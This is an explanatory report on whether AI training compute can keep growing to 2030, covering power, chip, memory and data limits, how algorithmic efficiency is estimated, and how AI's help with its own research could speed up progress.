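A developer with the money for a larger training run also needs chips, electricity and training data, and suppliers take years to add some of these. A run is technically feasible if suppliers could support it, provided that a developer orders early enough and pays. A feasibility study is therefore a projection, and anyone who quotes it as a forecast also assumes that a developer will probably do both.

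### Epoch's 2024 study

In 2024 the largest training runs used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. For Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, researchers worked out whether compute could keep growing 4x a year for six more years, which would give

5 × 10^25 × 4^6 = 2 × 10^29 FLOP

That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. They considered four constraints: electric power, chips, data and latency, the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a model and between its chips. For power and chips, they estimated the 2030 supply from the expansion plans of utilities and manufacturers, then counted only the 10% to 40% that one company might secure for a single training run lasting two to nine months.

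| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 GW of power, and that one company could devote about 8 GW to its largest run. The 2 × 10^29 FLOP run would be 5,000 times larger than the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW for 16,000 chips at 1,700 watts each. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of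 24, to about 200 times Llama's. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, which would reach 90 GW with growth of 15% a year. Other uses would take 60 GW, and one company could put 26% of the remaining 30 GW into its largest run.

The 8 GW figure is sensitive to its inputs because it comes from a small difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew 10% a year, less than 3 GW would be left for the run, and at 20% almost 16 GW would be. The calculation also assumes that a company can devote 80% of its AI capacity to one run. Epoch AI has since estimated that training, experiments and inference each take roughly a third of AI power. If the run got only a third, it would have 3.3 GW, which is too little, although a company could postpone experiments during a large run.

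Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the first limit and chips as the second. A run of that size is what the trend of 4x growth a year requires. At 5x a year, the rate that Epoch now reports for the largest language models, the 2030 run would need 7.8 × 10^29 FLOP, about four times as much. Someone who cites the study to defend 5x growth is therefore relying on the upper part of its ranges. The study also left open whether companies would invest the necessary hundreds of billions of dollars.

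Two years later, the supply of chips is within the range that Epoch projected. Epoch expected production to grow 30% to 100% a year and each year's chips to be 44% faster, so the computing power sold would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, it has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The largest known training run, Grok 4 in July 2025, was ahead of the 4x trend, and growth of 3x a year from there would still reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, also found continued growth feasible. It listed supply bottlenecks among the most credible reasons that growth might depart from the trend, along with investor sentiment, tight regulation and the automation of AI research.

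If training runs grow 4x a year while the supply of AI compute grows 2.5x, their share of that supply must rise 1.6x every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Taking all of it would multiply their compute by three to five, enough to sustain this growth for about three years. Developers can gain more time by training for longer or cutting back on experiments, but they also need compute to serve customers. In May, Epoch found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

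### Why larger investments take longer

Lead time, the period between planning a project and using the result, is another reason Epoch AI gives to expect slower growth even if investors are willing to pay. In a 2025 essay, Epoch estimated lead times for different amounts of investment in compute.

| What the developer must do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
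| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch expects investors to scale up in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking the returns on each step before paying for the next. If they need half a year of sales to judge each step, a $3 billion data centre comes into use about two years after the previous step, a $30 billion one three years after that, and a $300 billion one five years later. Compute investment then grows 3.2x a year during the first interval, 2.2x during the second and 1.6x during the third, even though every step succeeds and nobody runs out of money.

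Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds around a year to the lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion, had been growing 2.2x a year and at that rate would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Epoch is more certain of the effect's direction than of its size. Elsewhere in the essay it gives eight months per tenfold increase, which would shorten the five-year delay to roughly three years, and calls four months plausible, which would shorten it to less than two.

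The argument concerns a company's total stock of compute. Epoch thought training runs could still grow 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of that stock.

The weakest premise is that investors wait for revenue. In 2026 they often did not. Anthropic, for example, had signed contracts for computing power years ahead of the revenue to pay for it. Overlapping the steps removes the delay but increases the loss if demand disappoints. Lead times also vary widely. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site will take four to five years, longer than Epoch's estimate for a site of its size. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year, with little sign of slowing so far. But new chip factories have the longest lead times, and any slowdown they cause would appear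 only later in the decade.

Lead times also limit what can be built by a given date. Epoch's 2024 study assumed that an actor could get much more power by planning three to five years ahead. On that assumption, anyone who needs it in 2030 must decide by 2027. A chip factory planned in December 2026 will probably open in 2031. Forecasts of earlier milestones are safer because they rely less on future supply. Ana's date of February 2027 for month-long tasks depends almost entirely on chips already installed, whereas Ben's date of September 2028 also depends on future deliveries.

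### Memory in 2026

Memory has been in the tightest supply in 2026. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both HBM and advanced packaging in 2025. They can hardly take a larger share, so growth has to come from new capacity.

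Packaging is catching up. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites projections by the market research firm TrendForce that the packaging shortfall at TSMC, the main supplier, would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to 10% by the end of the year. It argues that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has become the binding constraint. Memory makers can convert production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but Sharma (2026), in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*, reports that each bit of HBM uses the capacity for about three ordinary bits. HBM took 23% of the industry's output of memory wafers in 2026, up from 19%, according to Dagens' *Rampant AI demand for memory fuels mounting global chip crunch*. Most of the industry's capacity could therefore still move to AI, with makers of phones, cars and game consoles bearing the shortage.

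Forecasts of how long the memory chip shortage will last differ by about two years. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) quotes the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, who expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and supply to balance demand no earlier than late 2028. SK Hynix, a leading producer, expects demand to exceed supply until 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*). The company has already committed more than half of its planned 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements, and one new $13 billion plant will not start until 2030, which fits Epoch's lead times. Both companies profit when buyers fear a shortage. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also warns that the industry could end up with too much capacity.

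A shortage can raise spending on AI without raising compute. The Korean brokerage KB Securities estimates that cloud companies will spend $1.3 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, up 60%, and that memory's share will rise from 40% to 57% (Kim, *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*). If both figures cover the same spending, memory spending grows 2.3x and spending on everything else grows only 15%. The brokerage was urging investors to buy memory shares, so its figures may be too high. Still, a chart of capital expenditure can't establish that compute is on trend, because some of the extra money may pay only for higher prices.

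So far the shortage has not stopped the growth of AI compute. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI. If chip supply were limiting growth, the computing power sold worldwide would grow more slowly while buyers kept offering more money. A reasonable threshold for that slowdown is growth below 1.9x a year, the bottom of the range in Epoch's 2024 study, for four quarters in a row. If spending fell at the same time, weak investment would be the likelier cause.

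### Power and grid connections

Of the three inputs, power involves the longest waits. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI found that new US power plants waited five years on average for a grid connection, that transformers could take two years to arrive and that transmission lines took about ten years to complete. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. A developer can therefore save years by generating electricity at the data centre, although a gas plant still needs a pipeline.

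In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the largest training run of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. They judge that planned US construction will probably support runs of about 10 GW, so energy is unlikely to stop compute from growing this decade. This supports their conclusion better for the lower half of their range than for the upper half. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an April 2025 projection by Epoch that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW. That is nearly twice the 5 GW that Epoch had considered the most likely maximum for one site, so a developer would probably have to split the run across several.

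Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, disagrees about which constraint matters most. *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), an unofficial summary of a March interview, reports his view that developers can solve the power problem with many kinds of generator, and that the final limit will be the machines that print advanced chips. ASML, the only company that makes these machines, produces about 70 a year and may reach 100 by 2030, a rise of less than 10% a year. If he is right, data centres will have power but too few chips, whereas if power is the first limit, finished chips will sit unused until data centres get electricity.

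### When the text runs out

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, which they measure in tokens. Bengio and colleagues put the stock of high-quality text on the public internet at about 10^13 tokens, or 10 trillion, and the growth of training datasets at 2.5x a year. If a dataset of size D grows by a factor g each year, it reaches a stock of size S after

t = log(S / D) / log(g) years

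The largest datasets in 2024 were already about 10 trillion tokens, so by this measure high-quality text had run out. Yet DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens that year. Developers can use text below the "high-quality" standard and train on the same text more than once.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated with 2024 figures), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues counted the stock more broadly. They estimated that the web pages indexed by search engines contain 510 trillion tokens, that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to use, and that training on it repeatedly is worth having three to five times as much. With values near the middle of those ranges, the stock is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens. The table applies the formula to several definitions of the stock, starting from 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024. The growth rates of 1.9x and 3x are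 the ends of their 95% interval.

| Stock of text | Tokens | Used up at 1.9x a year | At 2.5x | At 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality public text | 10 trillion | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, unfiltered | 130 trillion | 2028 | 2027 | 2026 |
| Indexed web, filtered and repeated | 400 trillion | 2030 | 2028 | 2027 |
| All online text, including private messages | 3,100 trillion | 2033 | 2030 | 2029 |

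The stock in the third row is 40 times that in the first, but at growth of 2.5x a year it lasts only four years longer. Villalobos and colleagues similarly give 2028 as their median, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The last row is mostly theoretical, because training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy and several competing companies hold the data.

Dataset growth may also slow. When developers divide compute efficiently between a larger model and more text, the dataset grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute needs only twice the text. At that pace the 400 trillion tokens would last until late 2029. But the 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run in Epoch's 2024 study would need about 800 trillion tokens, twice the stock. The study's conclusion therefore already depended on developers finding other data.

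### Ways round the shortage

Training on images and video could extend the supply of data. Epoch AI counted roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet, and guessed that each image or second is equivalent to 22 tokens of text. That would add 440 trillion tokens and about double the stock, enough for nine more months of growth at 2.5x a year. Epoch's range was 2 to 290 tokens per image or second, so the gain could be anywhere from five weeks to three years. Nobody knows how much training on video improves a model's reasoning, and Bengio and colleagues note that a single frame carries less meaning than a paragraph.

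Developers can also have existing models write new training text, known as synthetic data. Models can produce enough of it, since Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day. The concern is model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' output become steadily more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Epoch suggested that a model could write better text by using more compute on each answer, and estimated that this would take about as much compute as the training run itself. Doubling the total compute would use up half a year of growth at 4x a year, which is manageable, but in 2024 Epoch knew of no frontier model trained this way at scale.

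The most successful method so far is reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a program can check. The model's own attempts serve as the training data, so the supply is limited by compute and people's ability to devise new problems, not by the amount of text on the web. Bengio and colleagues credit this approach for the recent reasoning models, but doubt that it will work for creative writing, strategic planning or forming scientific hypotheses, where no program can check the answer. Developers could train a second model to grade the answers, but this idea remains largely theoretical.

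Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to overcome the shortage of text, and in 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%. Both judgements concern scaling in general, but there may be enough data for only some kinds of work. The contrast in METR's November tests between checkable tasks and the design of evaluations is consistent with this. Ana can fairly assume that training data will keep up for software tasks with automatic tests. If she wants her February 2027 date to cover a month of any office work, she needs a separate reason to think developers can train models on work that only people can judge.

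## Algorithmic efficiency: how it is measured and whether it lasts

A developer short of chips or text can still build a better model by using them more efficiently. Many forecasts assume that better methods will keep cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's level. Researchers infer this reduction, rather than measuring it directly, by comparing models that differ in size, training data and date, and their estimates depend on what they hold fixed.

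### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new algorithm over an old one, f(C), is the factor by which the new algorithm reduces the compute needed to match a model trained with compute C under the old one. If the old algorithm needs 10^24 FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^23, the gain is 4. "Algorithm" here means everything except the amount of compute, including the network's design, the training recipe and how compute is split between a larger model and more training text.

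The gain may depend on C because a new method can help large training runs more than small ones. Researchers usually score language models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Some loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest falls as a power of compute:

loss − unavoidable loss = K × C^(−a)

K and a are constants for each algorithm. If A and A′ have the same exponent a, the newer method saves the same multiple at every scale. If A′ has a larger exponent b, setting the two losses equal gives

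f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

and the gain keeps growing for as long as compute does. A test on small models then understates what the new method saves on large ones.

### What each estimate holds fixed

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on the same few collections of text, and fitted a formula in which loss depends on a model's size, the amount of training text and the date. The formula uses the date to represent better algorithms and assumes they make each parameter and token worth a fixed percentage more every year. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, and people usually round this to 3. The estimate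 covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text.

Ho and colleagues' total gain of 22,000x is less well supported than their rate. They got it by extending the trend from 2014 to 2023, and they say that their data contain no gain of even 10,000x. A total of 22,000x requires 3.0x a year for nine years, while halving compute requirements every 8.4 months gives only 7,400x. The ends of the interval for the halving time give about 190x and 17,000,000x. Other researchers often attach the 22,000x to 2012–2023, the years the data cover, which would lower the rate to 2.5x a year.

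The measured rate of progress can depend even more on the chosen level of performance than on the period. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, close to the best models of the time, it halved every 0.67 months. A year at that pace would cut the requirement about 250,000-fold, so the pace can only have held briefly after the first models reached a new record.

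Loss on a fixed text also misses much of what users care about, such as whether a model can solve a mathematics problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore uses a combined benchmark score, which reflects improvements made after pre-training as well. It estimates how much the score rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same, and attributes the rest of the rise to algorithms. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range of 1 (no algorithmic progress) to 50.

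The range is so wide because the answer is a remainder. Let k be the number of units by which the score rises when the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. The best models' scores rose about 0.55 units a year. If compute grew 4.5x a year, then

yearly saving from algorithms = e^(0.55/k) / 4.5

The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models is 0.168, which gives 5.9x. Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives 3.5x, and Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 22x. *Rosetta Stone* questions the Llama 3.1 value but does not explain it. One possible explanation, which also came up in the test of the horizon model, is that Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 models on too little text. Their scores would then understate the effect of compute, and the formula would attribute the difference to algorithms.

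Estimates of how fast developers catch up are much higher. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Catching up is easier than reaching a capability first, because developers know that the goal is reachable and can train a small model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). *Rosetta Stone* excludes distilled models because the compute behind them includes some of the stronger model's. A catch-up rate can help estimate how soon a small company could copy today's best model, but it should not be used to forecast how fast the best model improves.

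### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

Parker Whitfill, one of the researchers behind the horizon model, describes a flaw that affects nearly every estimate based on past models in his *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Companies choose how much compute and data to use after they have seen how good their algorithms are, which can bias estimates in either direction. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' gains to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If a company with better algorithms uses less data because it can win without more, data looks nearly useless and the fit overestimates progress.

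The second explanation has some support. In experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by that exponent, so Whitfill tentatively concludes that the rate is overstated by about a factor of nine. He stresses that other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

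The factor of nine applies to the growth rate. Dividing that rate by nine leaves a total gain of 3x over the nine years, while mistakenly dividing the 22,000x total would leave about 2,400x. A 3x gain is implausibly low, because controlled experiments have found a larger one even in tiny models, so selection probably explains only part of the gap between the exponents. In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether better algorithms were used with more data or less. He recommends experiments that vary compute and algorithms separately.

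### Taking the gains apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, a method known as ablation, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The better way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a change to where the network rescales its internal values by a factor of 1.87, and the newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, by a factor of 1.67. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments made a difference of less than 5%.

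These savings and the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer multiply to 21.7x, but the measured combined gain was 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern model work well together, so an old part reduces efficiency more there than it did in the model it came from. Part of the shortfall may come from how they measured it. When they reversed four of the newer changes at once, curves fitted across many model sizes put the efficiency loss at 1.33x, while single training runs put it at 2.7x. Multiplying the individual losses predicts 3.55x, so the gap is much smaller when measured with single runs.

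Three improvements were not easy to test: better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Including estimates of these from other studies brings the total gain at this scale to about 76x, far short of 22,000x.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain by comparing models at different scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the unavoidable level, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Their fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the gain should grow as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. The LSTM needs about a hundred times more compute to reach the lower loss, and 100^0.28 is 3.6, which matches the measured rise from 7.9x to 29x.

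They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and rebuilt the total gain since LSTMs from three parts:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352x | Yes |
| Better split between model size and text | 3.7x | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | No |
| Total | 3,360x | |

The better split between model size and training text came in 2022, when researchers showed that an influential 2020 recipe made models too large for the amount of text they learned from. This mistake wasted more compute as training runs grew. Because gains multiply, the two scale-dependent changes' share of the total gain is the logarithm of their product divided by the logarithm of the total, which is 88%. This share applies to the reconstructed total of 3,360x. Ho and colleagues' total is 22,000x, and the 6.5-fold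 difference remains unexplained.

The models behind these figures had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the largest needed around 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the gap between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x instead of 3,360x, although the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of it. The LSTM's exponent is the least certain number, because few people have tried to make LSTMs scale well and better settings might narrow the gap. But the test models read only 128 tokens at a time, and longer texts might have widened the gap because, as Ho and colleagues point out, transformers may be better than LSTMs at using long passages.

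Ho and colleagues give the Transformer much less credit. They estimate its gain at 7.2x, about a fifth of all progress on a logarithmic scale, while Gundlach and colleagues put that share at 72%. However, Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that the Transformer cuts the loss by the same proportion at every scale, so it cannot capture the growing advantage that these experiments suggest.

### Progress relative to what

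If gains depend on scale, their growth rate also depends on which older method researchers compare against. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and only adds compute. Compared with an LSTM of equal performance, its efficiency grows 63% a year without any new invention, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. But it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. A report that algorithmic efficiency "grew 63%" should therefore name the baseline, and a forecaster predicting how much methods will improve next year needs a recent one.

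The table compares the main estimates. The ranges for the two language-model studies that measure loss are the intervals above, converted to yearly rates.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts, with the same rate at every scale | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x |
| *Rosetta Stone* | Combined benchmark score, with the same rate at every scale | 6x | 1x–50x |
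| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss in controlled experiments, extended to the compute of each year's notable models | 2.1x | 1.8x–2.6x |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two further estimates for the whole process of building a model, 3.5x and 10x. It also gives Gundlach and colleagues' rate as 2.5x at the frontier and 1.5x for small models, though the current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives 2.1x at the frontier.

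### Multiplying the growth rates

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, multiply three annual growth rates to make a forecast: 1.5x for compute per dollar, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25x, which they round down to 10x a year, or ten-billion-fold over a decade. They warn that every factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

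Effective compute is a product, so multiplying the past growth rates of its parts gives its past growth, whatever caused them. The dispute begins when a forecaster changes one rate and leaves the others alone. Genewein and colleagues do this when they consider slower growth in investment. They keep hardware at 1.5x a year and algorithms at 3x, and conclude that the cost of running a given AI workload would still fall at least 4x a year. Their conclusion is about finished models, which the training experiments do not cover, but the same step in a forecast of new models assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the old pace without the extra compute.

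Suppose that spending on training compute stops growing altogether. Compute then grows 1.5x a year, from better hardware alone, instead of 3.75x. If the algorithmic gains are independent, they stay at 3x. If they depend fully on compute, they shrink in the same proportion, in logarithms, as compute growth does:

3^(log 1.5 / log 3.75) = 1.4x a year

The table also includes a case in which half of the gains depend on compute. It converts effective compute into capability using Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises 6.5 points for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of effective compute. The last column gives the time needed to gain 25 points, or about five doublings of the time horizon, which is the increase Ana and Ben needed to get from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon to a month of work.

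| Case | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Index points a year | Time for 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 3.75x | 3.0x | 11.25x | 15.7 | 19 months |
| Spending flat, gains independent | 1.5x | 3.0x | 4.5x | 9.8 | 2.6 years |
| Spending flat, half of gains depend on compute | 1.5x | 2.05x | 3.1x | 7.3 | 3.4 years |
| Spending flat, all gains depend on compute | 1.5x | 1.4x | 2.1x | 4.8 | 5.2 years |

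The first row comes close to the 15.5 points a year that Epoch measured after April 2024, so the inputs are at least consistent with one another. In the last row, the slowdown affects both chips and algorithms. After five years, effective compute is 41 times its starting level, compared with about 1,800 times if the gains are independent. The dependence works in both directions, so a forecaster who expects spending to speed up would have to raise both rates.

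The slope of 6.5 points may be too steep. It comes from comparing models of different dates, and newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, the problem Whitfill identified. The Llama families in *Rosetta Stone* imply a slope of about 4 points. At that slope, algorithms must have contributed more of the past rise, and independent gains would add 25 points in about 2.1 years. The last row would hardly change, because everything in it slows by the same proportion.

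Gundlach and colleagues' 88% can't simply replace the half in the table. The Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, so a large part of its gain came with the invention and only the rest from later growth in compute. Their result shows that the share of efficiency gains that needs larger runs is above zero, but not how large that share will be next year.

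### The case that the gains will last

Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had sped up or slowed down by splitting their data at each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every split, much faster for the split at the start of 2017 and slightly faster for the others. They found no sign of a slowdown after the Transformer, though their method could have missed small changes.

Some algorithmic gains clearly don't depend on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. The later runs are smaller, so scaling up cannot have produced this gain. However, GPT-2 is an easy baseline to improve on, because its developers knew little of what is now known about training such models.

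GPT-4 and GPT-5 allow a more direct test. On *Rosetta Stone*'s scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scores 2.65. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much training compute. With the average Llama slope, that explains 0.19 of the 1.05-unit rise. Getting the rest from compute would have required another 165-fold increase, so algorithms improved by the equivalent of about 8x a year. With Llama 2's steeper slope, the rate is about 5.5x. Both rates exceed the 3x a year that forecasters usually assume.

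Part of that improvement came from reasoning, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues quote an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more pre-training compute, but these models use much more compute to answer each question. Their own reconstruction only covers methods up to 2023 and excludes reasoning.

Cunningham and colleagues raise another possibility. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their employers kept building larger ones. If compute stopped growing, the same people might look for methods that work at a fixed size. Genewein and colleagues are optimistic for a different reason. They think most past improvement came from many small changes that add up, so continued improvement does not require repeating any single discovery.

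### The case that the gains will run out

Gundlach and colleagues' decomposition supports the opposite answer to this last question. Most of the small changes they tested saved less than 1.5x, and nearly all the rest of the gain came from adopting the Transformer and correcting the balance between model size and training text, which developers cannot do again. On this view, progress at the old rate requires another discovery on the scale of the Transformer. Such a method could look worse than existing ones in small experiments, so limits on compute would make it harder to find as well as to use.

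Some improvements also have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, so its efficiency can at most double. Even an improvement without a ceiling may soon stop mattering if it affects only part of the work. If two necessary steps each use half the compute, making one ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original, a gain of 1.8x. Making it a million times as efficient raises the gain only to about 2x.

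Better data may account for much of the progress these studies attribute to algorithms. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot separate the two. Cunningham and colleagues quote the view that most algorithmic progress is really data progress, and think filtering pre-training text brings a one-time gain. They are more hopeful about continued gains from the tasks used in later training, because developers can pay for more of them.

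The most serious limit may be the amount of research required. Cunningham and colleagues put growth at 2x to 3x a year for research staff at the leading AI companies and about 3.3x for the world's AI chips. In their rough calibration, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. If efficiency keeps growing at the same rate as effort, slowing effort growth to 1.7x a year would eventually slow efficiency growth to 1.7x as well.

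This limit would apply even if the final training runs never needed to grow. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. GPT-5's modest training run is thus good evidence against the claim that better algorithms need larger final runs, but weak evidence about whether they need larger research budgets. The horizon model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker relies on that link between algorithmic progress and research compute. OpenAI's research budget was growing fast throughout, and the companies have not published how efficiency responds when a budget stops growing. Using AI to do the research might weaken the link, though the AI would need compute too.

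Developers' existing contracts make a sudden stop in research spending unlikely in the next year or two, so 3x a year is a reasonable assumption for that period whichever side is right. Over five years or more, a forecaster who expects spending to slow should also lower the algorithmic rate or explain why it would hold. If spending levels off, the index in the table above would keep rising by about 10 points a year if algorithmic gains are independent of compute, and by about 5 if they are not.

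## The assumption about AI speeding up its own development

AI models now do part of the research that produces better algorithms. If better models speed up that research, each improvement helps produce the next, and a trend fitted to earlier years will underestimate later progress. Whether this happens depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and on whether a shortage of researchers or compute limits the research.

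### The feedback argument

The equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used for algorithmic progress also describes this loop:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI models and compute for experiments. As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find as A rises. Now hold the number of researchers and chips fixed. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort. If a 1% rise in A raises R by φ%, then

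growth rate of A ∝ A^(λφ − β)

Progress speeds up by itself if the strength of the loop, φ × λ/β, is greater than 1. Suppose λ and β both equal 1 and algorithms become four times as efficient. Each further percentage gain then takes four times the effort. If φ is 0.5, research effort only doubles, so the growth rate halves. If φ is 1.5, research effort rises eightfold, so the growth rate doubles.

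Cunningham and colleagues call the second case self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. "Recursive self-improvement" appears in their title, but they don't use it as a technical term. Two of them explain why in a note (METR, 2026). Some people use the phrase for any feedback from models to model improvement, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth or research without humans.

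A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal. At a strength of 0.5, each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the original gain. If staff and compute keep growing at their usual rates, algorithms therefore improve at least twice as fast as they would without AI's help. In general the multiple is 1/(1 − strength), which makes exponential growth steeper but doesn't cause an explosion. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly points out that each improvement can take more work even while progress accelerates in calendar time.

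### What a straight line assumes

Even a plain extrapolation makes an assumption about feedback, though people sometimes present it as a neutral choice that leaves feedback out. Ben's doubling time of 207 days comes mostly from years when AI gave researchers almost no help. By extending it, he assumes that AI's help will stay negligible, or that harder ideas and slower growth in staff and chips will cancel it. Ana's doubling time of 89 days comes from the period since 2024, when coding agents began to be useful, so she assumes that feedback will keep adding about as much as it did on average in that period.

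METR found that Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which shows how much this choice matters. The table gives the progress that the next two years would bring, measured in years at the old pace.

| Assumption about the pace | Progress in two years |
|---|---|
| It falls back to the old rate | 2 years' worth |
| It stays at 1.9 times the old rate | 3.8 years' worth |
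| It starts at 1.9 times the old rate and multiplies by 1.9 again every year | 7.7 years' worth |

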